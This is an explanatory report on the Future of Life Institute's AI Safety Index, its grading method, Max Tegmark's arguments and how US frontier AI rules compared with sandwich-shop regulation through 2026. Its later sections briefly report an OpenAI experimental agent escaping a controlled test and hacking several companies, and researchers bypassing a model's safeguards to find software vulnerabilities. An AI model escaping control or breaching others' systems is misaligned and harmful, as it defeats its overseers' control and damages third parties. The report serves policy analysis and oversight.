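# Max Tegmark, the AI Safety Index and the claim that AI is "less regulated than sandwiches"

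## What is the AI Safety Index, and how are its grades worked out?

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, publishes it roughly every six months. FLI gathers evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts uses it to grade the company's safety practices from A to F. Four editions have appeared since December 2024, and no company has scored above a C+ in any of them. Max Tegmark, who co-founded FLI and speaks for it publicly, uses the grades to argue for safety standards that are set by law and enforced with penalties. He has said that AI in the United States is less regulated than sandwiches. How well the grades support his argument depends partly on how FLI and its panel produce them.

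### FLI and its campaigns

FLI says its purpose is to reduce large-scale risks and steer powerful new technologies to benefit humanity, and it concentrates on AI. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause on large-scale AI training. Time counted 30,000 signatories. In October 2025 it issued the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and the signatories want its development prohibited until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

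Tegmark, an MIT professor who does AI research, was president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) when the index launched, according to the first edition's page, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2024). He still had that title on the December 2025 page, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) called him FLI's chair, and FLI's newsletter, *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), named Anthony Aguirre as the institute's CEO.

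### From evidence to letters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first chooses which companies to grade. For the fourth edition, described in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it took a snapshot of Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on April 11, 2026. It also considered which firms were still investing in frontier systems and sought at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. FLI used some discretion, keeping DeepSeek for one more edition although it had no model in the top ten on the snapshot date, as it had done for Meta in December 2025.

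Then come the indicators, the specific practices on which FLI collects facts. The July 2026 edition has 37 of them in six domains. One from each gives the flavour:

- Risk assessment: whether the company runs human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how far a model increases people's ability to cause real-world harm.
- Current harms: how the company's flagship model scores on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark.
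- Safety frameworks, a company's published rules for which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold: whether the company turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds.
- Existential safety, the domain for plans to keep control of AI as capable as humans or more so: what technical controls the company uses to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour when its own staff use a model.
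- Governance and accountability: how much of the company's whistleblowing system outsiders can see.
- Information sharing: whether the company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a deployed model.

FLI's team collects evidence from model documentation, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and press reports, with a cut-off of June 3, 2026. It also emails each company a survey on matters that firms seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing rules, outside testing and the internal use of models. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, so a company that ignores it may score lower both for not answering and because there is less evidence to grade.

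Each panellist gives a company a single letter grade for a whole domain, rather than scoring the 37 indicators separately, and decides how much each indicator should count. Panellists grade only the domains that fit their expertise. A short scale describes the letters in absolute terms. In governance, for example, an A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels", and an F means "no credible accountability framework". Panellists don't grade on a curve, so all nine companies could in principle get an A.

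### From letters to an overall grade

FLI uses the US grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the panellists' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Every domain counts equally, so the four indicators under existential safety together count as much as the ten under information sharing.

FLI then turns the average back into a letter, and a small difference in the average can change the letter. The published grades show that the point values are minimums, so a company needs 2.3 for a C+ and 2.7 for a B-. OpenAI got a C+ with 2.31 in December 2025 and a C with 2.28 in July 2026. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter instead, OpenAI would have had a C+ both times, and Anthropic, at 2.67 and then 2.66, would have had a B- both times. FLI seems to have misapplied its own cut-off in the July 2026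 report, because the results chapter gives OpenAI "C+, 2.28" directly above a table that gives it a C.

A single grader can lower a company's overall score by more than 0.03, the amount OpenAI's score fell. If three people grade a domain, the minimum FLI set in December 2025, and one of them gives a C+ (2.3) instead of a B (3.0), the domain score drops by 0.23 and the overall score by about 0.04. Readers cannot calculate the exact scores from the published letters, because each letter covers a range of scores and its point value is the bottom of that range. OpenAI's six domain letters for July 2026 average 2.10 in point values, but its overall score was 2.28.

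The overall grades for the four editions are below, with scores in brackets. They come from FLI's two-page summary *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), its July and December 2025 reports, both titled *AI Safety Index* (2025), and its July 2026 report.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Panellists | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
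| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
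| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

In *AI Safety Index* (2026), the two-page summary of the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute writes that "no company exceeds C-" in existential safety, and the full report repeats the phrase. This is strictly true, but it makes the leading companies' grades sound better than they are, because no company got a C- either. In both documents, the highest grade in the domain is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share. Google DeepMind has a D, and the other six companies have an F.

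### Comparing one edition with another

FLI says that it keeps its indicators "largely stable across iterations" so that readers can follow each company over time. That is a fair description of the last three editions, but the index changed substantially between the first, in December 2024, and the second, in July 2025. FLI cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and shortened the survey. Two of the seven panellists, Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, left, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined. Anthropic's score rose by half a point between the two editions, and OpenAI's by more than three quarters of a point. The companies may well have improved, but these changes make it impossible to tell from the scores how much of the rise is due to improvement.

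FLI has made smaller changes since then. In December 2025 it dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attack, because it could not repeat them on newer models, and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It also added three indicators for voluntary commitments, including endorsement of FLI's own Statement on Superintelligence. In July 2026 it added two indicators under current harms, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use.

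The Chinese companies' scores show how hard it is to separate these effects. In July 2025 FLI conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric", since it gives weight to self-governance and disclosure, which Chinese corporate culture values less. For the next edition, FLI gave the panel a briefing on Chinese regulation, and two new panellists joined, Yi Zeng of Beijing and Sharon Li of Wisconsin. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled, from 0.37 to 1.02, and Z.ai's rose from 0.62 to 1.12. Six months later, the panel still had the briefing and both new members, but DeepSeek's score had fallen to 0.47.

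Adding a company should matter least. It changes the ranking, but with absolute standards it shouldn't change the other companies' grades, as long as panellists don't compare the nine companies they see side by side on one sheet.

A company's overall score can also stay almost the same while its grades in individual domains change. Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66 between the last two editions. Its grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ and its grade for information sharing from A- to B+, while its grades in the other four domains each rose by one step.

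David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on every panel. The same three companies have taken the top three places every time, with Anthropic first. Readers can probably rely on the broad gap between those three and the rest, but not on score differences of a few hundredths between editions.

### Objections to the method

The index grades what companies disclose about their practices, not how dangerous their models are. FLI mostly accepts this. It writes that it cannot easily distinguish poor transparency from poor implementation, and that it has to assume official company reports are truthful. It also says it cannot assess some critical practices, such as how much a company spends on protecting its model weights (the trained parameters, with which a thief could run the model). In response, it says it picks indicators for which meaningful evidence exists and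 uses the survey to fill gaps. The current harms domain is a partial exception because it includes test results for the models themselves, but FLI asks readers to treat those results as a floor. A low grade therefore means that a company has not shown the panel that it is careful, though it may be careful in private. Mistral complains more narrowly that the approach penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify.

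In *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices*, McDermid (2024), head of a centre for the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, found the first edition's low grades unsurprising. Frontier models are very complex, and the companies' frameworks rely on testing a model after it is built, whereas traditional safety engineers would design for safety from the start. But McDermid also argued that the science of evaluation needs strengthening so that people can understand the strengths and limitations of any evaluation.

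Two of the closest other ratings of the same companies feed into the index, so their agreement with it would not be independent confirmation of its grades. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, supplied the assessment that FLI used in the index's safety frameworks domain in July 2025. Since December 2025, FLI has used SaferAI's indicators but left all the scoring to its own panel. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, supplies much of the tracking of safety research in the existential safety domain. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is more independent, but it measures only transparency, and the editions that FLI lists date from 2023 and 2024.

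Another complaint is that FLI keeps each panellist's grades confidential, and the method chapter does not explain why. FLI publishes averages and unattributed remarks, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that all seven panellists agreed or that some gave Bs and others Ds. It also publishes the complete grading sheets and survey answers, so readers can grade the companies themselves. That is more than many ratings provide, but it does not show how far the panel disagreed. Panellists differed on at least one point. For companies with no whistleblowing policy and no known scandal, some found "not much to evaluate" under governance, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

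Some of the panellists are campaigners. Axios pointed out that several share significant concerns about advanced AI, naming Russell, Krueger and Maharaj. Revanur is president of Encode, a youth-led group that advocates for AI regulation. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" on the July 2026 results page, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). FLI says it chose people for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and in 2024 it explained that it had preferred academics to people from industry to avoid such conflicts. This addresses financial interests but not beliefs, and FLI acknowledges elsewhere that panellists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". A panel that thought loss of control unlikely would probably grade existential safety more leniently, but it is harder to see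 why it would think better of a company that has no safety framework to read.

FLI is also a campaigner, and its two-page summary openly describes the index's aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its defence is that unpaid outsiders do all the grading. But FLI picks those outsiders, selects the companies and indicators, and assembles the evidence, so this is a better defence of the grades than of how the assessment is set up.

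The most serious worry is circularity. If companies lose marks for opposing regulation, a campaigner who cites those low marks as a reason to regulate is partly assuming the conclusion. The indicator list gives this objection some support. The information sharing domain includes both endorsement of the Statement on Superintelligence and a company's engagement with AI safety laws. Its grading scale gives an A to a company that "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards", and an F to one whose messaging undermines safety regulation. In December 2025 FLI listed reducing lobbying against state AI safety rules among the ways OpenAI and Google DeepMind could improve their future scores. FLI defends these indicators by arguing that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, and that developers have unusual expertise and credibility when they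 advise governments.

The effect on the grades looks small, however. Z.ai's Peng Zhang is the only chief executive of a graded company to have signed the Statement, yet the panel gave Z.ai a D for information sharing in July 2026. Anthropic, none of whose leaders signed, got a B+. A cruder test is to leave out the whole information-sharing domain. From the published figures, Anthropic would then score about 2.5, OpenAI about 2.2 and Google DeepMind between 1.8 and 1.9. Those three would keep their order, and no company's overall letter would rise. The indicators that mention regulation are therefore not the reason the grades are low, though the published averages cannot rule out that panellists may let a company's politics influence their grades in other domains.

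## What has Tegmark said about each edition, and how have the companies replied?

Tegmark has asked for more over time. In December 2024 he presented the grades as information for the public. By July 2025 he was citing them as proof that AI needs legislation, and in July 2026 he also called for a ban on AI that improves itself. Few companies have replied publicly, and most replies describe the company's own safety work without disputing a grade or mentioning legislation.

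### December 2024

FLI announced the first edition in a press release, Hardin's *AI Safety Index Released* (2024). In it, Tegmark said FLI wanted to "give the public a clear picture" of where the companies stood, and that people should listen to the panel because its members had decades of combined experience. He asked nothing of lawmakers. He also told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the index was not meant to shame anybody. FLI had called for a pause in 2023, so his gentle tone probably reflected how he hoped companies would receive the index more than his views on regulation.

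Tegan Maharaj, one of the panellists, told Time that good intentions can easily mislead "if nobody's holding you accountable", and that companies' in-house evaluations were not enough without independent oversight.

Time also sought comment from all six companies. Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not respond, and the magazine could not reach Zhipu AI.

### July 2025

Seven months later, in FLI's release, Hardin's *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (2025), Tegmark concluded from the grades that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that the only solution was legally binding standards like those for medicine, food and airplanes. He found it "pretty crazy" that companies still opposed regulation while claiming to be only years away from superintelligence.

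Most of the scores had risen, however. Of the six companies in the first edition, only Zhipu AI scored lower in the second, and even Google DeepMind, the company in FLI's headline, had improved. Changes to the index may have affected the scores, but the overall results were not evidence that self-regulation was getting worse. Tegmark based his case on how low the grades still were, and on the panel's view that no company had a robust strategy for controlling the systems it was building.

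In City AM's *AI giants 'fundamentally unprepared' for dangers of human level intelligence*, Tegmark also likened the situation to building a gigantic nuclear power plant in New York City, due to open the following week, with no plan to prevent a meltdown. A Google DeepMind spokesperson objected that "these recent reports" did not take everything into account. The plural "reports" probably includes SaferAI's ratings, which came out on the same day.

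This objection to the evidence is fair up to a point, but a company can supply the missing information through FLI's survey. OpenAI shared information for the July edition, and Hardin lists this and its decision to publish its whistleblowing policy among the reasons it overtook Google DeepMind.

### December 2025

In FLI's release for the third edition, Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), Tegmark said that US AI companies were still "less regulated than restaurants" and lobbying against binding standards, despite an uproar over AI-powered hacking and over AI driving people to psychosis and self-harm. He told Euronews that AI was "less regulated than sandwiches", a phrase used in the headline of Davies's *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*. He added that none of the companies had a plan for controlling AI as capable as humans.

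Tegmark blamed competition more than bad faith. In Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card*, he said that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to rush out products before their rivals do. If that is right, a company that slows down alone loses business, and only a rule that binds every company can prevent this. He proposed ending the "corporate welfare" of exempting AI from rules that other industries must follow, and requiring companies to convince experts that a model is safe before they sell it.

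Euronews asked the eight companies to respond, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had replied when it updated the article. Anthropic, for example, had not responded to the panel's criticism that it had stopped its human uplift trials and started training on users' conversations by default.

The panel had criticised OpenAI for ambiguous safety thresholds, too little independent oversight and lobbying against state AI safety laws. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in safety research, shares its frameworks and evaluations, and tests its models "both internally and with independent experts". Testing by independent experts is relevant to the complaint about oversight, but those experts may have no power to stop a model's release. The spokesperson did not mention thresholds or lobbying.

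Google DeepMind's reply addressed the criticism less directly. The panel had complained that the company undermines its external evaluators' independence by paying them. The spokesperson described a "rigorous, science-led approach" and pointed to the company's safety framework, which contains protocols for identifying and reducing severe risks before they appear. The panel had already credited the company with improving that framework.

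### July 2026

Tegmark's comments on the fourth edition focused on broken promises. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pause commitments, which are pledges to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. In the release, which Axios quoted, Tegmark said that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". In an interview for Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), he said that voluntary commitments "were never going to be enough" and that the companies had "all broken promises now".

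That is a stronger charge than the panel's. Sabina Nong, who led FLI's evidence-gathering, told Krishan that Anthropic used to promise to pause on its own, but now says it will only consider pausing if its competitors do the same. She said OpenAI has attached similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta have cancelled their commitments. On this account, the companies changed their pledges first, so none carried on past a threshold while its pledge was still in force. The difference may not matter much to Tegmark's argument, since a pledge that a company can rewrite whenever it likes does little to restrain it.

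His other complaint was about military work, which all four companies had once ruled out and then taken up "one after the other". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has come closest to answering, though he was speaking to Bloomberg and not about the index. The panel had criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a girls' school in Iran. According to Krishan, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that even such a use would not violate the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Nong criticises the red lines Amodei relies on, because they rule out certain uses, such as fully autonomous weapons, but do not address the consequences of the uses they permit.

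Mistral, which was new to the index, disputed the method. It told Axios that businesses using its open models decide how to adapt them and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone, and that open models under independent scrutiny are the check on that power. The second argument may be right, but it is about who should control AI and doesn't show how careful Mistral is. Openness alone also cannot explain the low grades, because xAI, a closed American developer, also got an F and scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both release open models. Mistral had not answered FLI's survey, where it could have described its own precautions.

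None of these replies addresses Tegmark's demand for legislation. He repeated it to Krishan with some sympathy for people inside the companies, who he said "feel really trapped in this race" and need binding standards "on everyone" to get out of it.

Tegmark went further in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, broadcast on July 30. OpenAI had just disclosed that an experimental agent had escaped from a controlled test and hacked several other companies. Tegmark said that nobody should be allowed to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own more capable successor. Such a ban would apply to research inside a company even if the company never released anything, whereas the standards he had called for earlier, like those for medicines and restaurants, would apply before a product's release.

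### Who answers the survey

Tegmark cites the survey as evidence that companies now take the index seriously. He told Axios that they had little or no interest in the survey at first. By December 2025, five of the eight graded companies had answered it, and Meta was the only one of the five American companies that had not, according to Tech Brew. FLI said in its release that five companies had taken part "for the first time", which presumably means that the number had never been so high, since OpenAI had already contributed to the July edition.

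The number of companies taking part has not risen since. By July 2026 Meta had joined but xAI had dropped out, so the count was again five, this time out of nine. Tegmark stressed that this was more than half and told Axios, "It shows that they care."

Answering may show only that the companies care about the grade. Since answering can raise its score, a company has a reason to reply even if it plans to change nothing. Meta's score rose once it answered and xAI's fell when it stopped, as this would suggest, though xAI's half-point fall probably has other causes too.

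Changes in what companies do would be better evidence. Tegmark's example, given to Tech Brew, was that Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. A few months earlier, OpenAI had improved its standing in the index partly by publishing its own. Both companies might have done this anyway, but a public grade could plausibly prompt such an easy, visible improvement. Keeping a promise to pause is much harder, and the same two companies weakened or dropped theirs while FLI was grading them. Tegmark also told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", which outsiders cannot check.

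### Where the sandwich came from

The sandwich line does not appear in FLI's releases for the first two editions, although Tegmark was already listing food among regulated products in July 2025. He was using the line by November 21, 2025, when the podcast Doom Debates released *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), less than two weeks before the third edition came out. Ball is a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In his opening statement, Tegmark said the United States has "more regulations on sandwiches than superintelligence", according to the transcript published by Shapira, the host. When Tegmark later asked whether this was reasonable, Ball replied that America overregulates sandwiches.

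Other people had compared AI regulation with food regulation earlier that year. In June, the Times Union commentary *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025) made the same argument about New York's street vendors. Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the index's first panel, may have used the sandwich comparison before Tegmark did. mhnabil's blog post *Even a Sandwich Has More Rules Than AI* begins with the blogger listening to Bengio's TED talk of April 8, 2025, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*. The post's title seems more likely to come from the talk than to be the blogger's own invention.

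Tegmark also makes a blunter claim, that AI is not regulated at all. In an undated CNBC interview that MIT News excerpts, he called AI the only industry that is "completely unregulated". He said much the same to the Los Angeles Times in December 2025, and was still making the sandwich comparison that month. He made both claims to Tech Brew, calling AI less regulated than sandwiches and then "basically not regulated at all".

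At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Tegmark said "sandwich shops" instead of "sandwiches", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026). A few months later an interviewer at MIT quoted the line to him. Asked in Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI* why AI had escaped regulation, he said that the industry is new and that AI companies now lobby more than "all the other industries combined, pretty much". He gave no figures for the lobbying claim. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet starts from his comparison but suggests another explanation, that most people find it unnatural to regulate numbers moving around on a computer.

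The versions do not all make the same claim. A single American law that applies to AI would refute "completely unregulated" but not "less regulated than restaurants", which depends on how the two sets of rules compare. The version Tegmark used against Ball compares sandwiches with superintelligence, which nobody had yet built.

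## Is AI less regulated than a sandwich shop?

Tegmark made the comparison most fully when he spoke to Tech Brew in December 2025. He said that someone opening a sandwich shop near Times Square needs a health inspector to check that the kitchen is "not full of rats" before selling the first sandwich, while a company could release superintelligence without any inspection or approval.

This illustration and Tegmark's shorter versions of it mix three claims: that AI has no rules, that it has fewer rules than food service, and that companies can release a model without official approval. How true each claim is depends on the date, because the rules changed between December 2025, when he spoke, and December 2026.

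### A sandwich shop in New York

The owner of the shop needs a permit from the city's Department of Health and Mental Hygiene. It costs most establishments $280 and lasts a year, according to NYC Business' guide for owners, *Food Service Establishment Permit*. A supervising manager has to pass a food-protection course and be on site at all times, and the owner has to show proof of workers' compensation and disability insurance. Establishments need the permit regardless of size or profit, including soup kitchens and churches that give food away.

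But a shop may open 22 days after applying, even if the permit hasn't arrived and nobody from the department has seen the kitchen. The department visits unannounced after the shop opens. The owner needs an inspection first only to open sooner. Tegmark therefore got the central detail of his illustration wrong, and he made the same mistake in his debate with Ball, when he said that someone has to check a restaurant's kitchen before it can open. His claim might have been true in another city, because the Food Code, a model that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers to states, calls for an inspection before opening.

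New York relies more on enforcement afterwards. Every shop gets an unscheduled inspection each year, and it can't turn the inspector away the way an AI company can leave FLI's survey unanswered. The city also fines owners for pests. NYC Health Department's *Food Service Operators*, a page for owners, covers the letter-grade cards that the department gives restaurants. If inspectors find a public health hazard, the owner has to correct it before the inspection ends, or the department may close the restaurant until the problem is fixed. This rule, from the department's 2014 form *Pre-Permit and Optional Consultative Inspections for Food Service Establishments*, applies even to advisory inspections that owners request.

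### A frontier developer in December 2025

When Tegmark spoke, no American law written for the safety of frontier models was in force. President Trump had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give a federal standards agency access to their major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not cover every frontier company or make the test results public.

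California was about to change this. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, a few weeks after Tegmark's interview. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country.

AI companies still had other laws to obey. People harmed by a chatbot could sue its developer, and some were doing so. Hospitals and banks had to follow their industries' rules when they used AI. New York enacted rules for chatbots in 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the White House issued an order in December 2025 to limit the effect of state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

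### What the states have added

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. The pre-release report is the closest the law comes to Tegmark's kitchen inspection, but a company can post it and launch the model without waiting for approval.

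Large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish or face civil penalties, according to the summary in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). This makes their promises more binding than before. However, each company still writes its own framework and decides how much risk it will tolerate, while a sandwich shop has to meet a health code that the city wrote.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same frameworks and pre-release reports as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

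Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. OpenAI, like the sandwich shop, will then have to file papers before opening but won't have to pass an inspection. Only the shop is inspected afterward. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required outside audits, but MultiState notes that the final one does not. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

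Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and will be the closest counterpart to the yearly kitchen inspection, although a restaurant's inspector works for the government and can close the restaurant.

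### What Washington has added

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), inviting developers to show the government their most capable models early. A company can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that might escape its developer's control would therefore qualify only if it was also good at hacking. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and the Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

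Ten days later, on June 12, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable to the public on June 9, along with Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. After the release, officials learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The controls barred access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

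Anthropic, which had an interest in downplaying the problem, found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on Fable after 18 days. According to CyberScoop, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

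This was much like closing a restaurant until the owner deals with a hazard, except that the Health Department follows a published code. Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

OpenAI's next release came closer to the approval that Tegmark says is missing. On June 26 the company launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the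 administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step creates one. On this view, OpenAI's compliance was voluntary only in name, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The Center for American Progress often criticizes the administration, but others had reached the same view by the end of June. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the GPT-5.6 delay as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a senior fellow, called the executive order an involuntary, de facto licensing regime.

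The legal journal Just Security argues, however, that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. A company may well need approval in practice, but outsiders cannot look up when it does or what it has to show.

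| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Disclosure | Incident reports | Audit | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Within 15 days | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yearly from 2028 | No |
| Federal executive order | In force since June 2026 | To the government, voluntary | No | No | No, on paper |
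| Export controls on Anthropic | Lifted on Fable 5 after 18 days | No | No | No | Needed to return to the market |

Tegmark's claim is about the United States, and other governments regulate AI differently. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require approval before release. China comes closer to requiring approval. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes pre-release vetting, says the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. That veto also covers what the products may say, so it is partly censorship.

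### Ball's objections

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball responded that America overregulates sandwiches. He did not deny that they have more rules than superintelligence. If he is right, AI could have fewer rules than food service and still have enough, so the comparison alone can't show how much regulation AI needs. But he did not say which restaurant rules he would drop, and he added that in many other ways the country probably does not overregulate food.

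His more substantial objection was about what the law should regulate. He argued that American law succeeds when it regulates the restaurant that serves the sandwich. The restaurant probably uses computers to get its ham and bread delivered, but nobody regulates the computers for that, because they are general-purpose tools. Ball would treat AI models the same way and apply rules where a danger enters the physical world. To stop someone making a pathogen with AI's help, for example, he favours requiring companies that synthesise genetic material to screen their orders. He worked on such policies in the White House.

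Tegmark replied by imagining OpenAI across the street from the sandwich shop, free to release superintelligence without breaking any law. He compares the restaurant to the AI company, and the new state laws also place their duties on AI companies. California's law requires developers to publish their precautions and report accidents but doesn't tell them how to build a model, so Ball's point about the restaurant's computers is a weak objection to it. Ball's approach also requires someone downstream of the developer to regulate, such as a supplier of genetic material, who can refuse a suspicious order. But when OpenAI's experimental agent escaped from a test and hacked several companies in 2026, no customer had used it yet.

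Ball said he had supported some AI laws that did not burden developers much. He expects safety standards for general models to emerge gradually over the next decade or longer, once experience and court cases have shown what works. Tegmark agreed that this was how society had dealt with fire and cars, but argued that this approach fails for technologies so powerful that one mistake is too many, such as hydrogen bombs. He added that research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them needs special facilities and advance approval, and that nobody requires the same of research on AI that improves itself.

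Tegmark had told Tech Brew that AI is the only American industry making powerful technology that is less regulated than sandwiches. Ball offered Lumina as a possible counterexample. The company sells genetically engineered bacteria that customers brush onto their teeth and then carry for life. According to Ball, it could do this without consulting the FDA because the law classes the bacteria as a probiotic.

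Ball also argued that AI companies already face civil liability. A company that releases a system recklessly, or with gross negligence, can be sued for the resulting deaths, injuries and property damage, and he expected chatbot developers to lose some of the cases then in court. But customers can sue a sandwich shop too, and New York still inspects it. Liability therefore subjects AI to some rules, but it doesn't make AI more regulated than food service.

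Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that liability would not help in that case. He added that if someone used a model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the lawsuits would bankrupt OpenAI and still not fully compensate the victims. He called such extreme risks a classic case for public policy that goes beyond reactive liability.

The two still disagreed about how likely the worst outcome is. Ball put the chance of AI taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people at roughly 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of humans losing control at over 90% if AI stays unregulated. Ball's concession holds whichever of them is right, because a pandemic far short of extinction could also cost more than any company can pay.

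### The three claims a year apart

The claim that AI has no rules was false in December 2025, when companies already faced lawsuits and state laws on particular uses. Tegmark could accurately have said then that no American law in force set safety duties specifically for frontier developers, but that stopped being true when SB 53 took effect.

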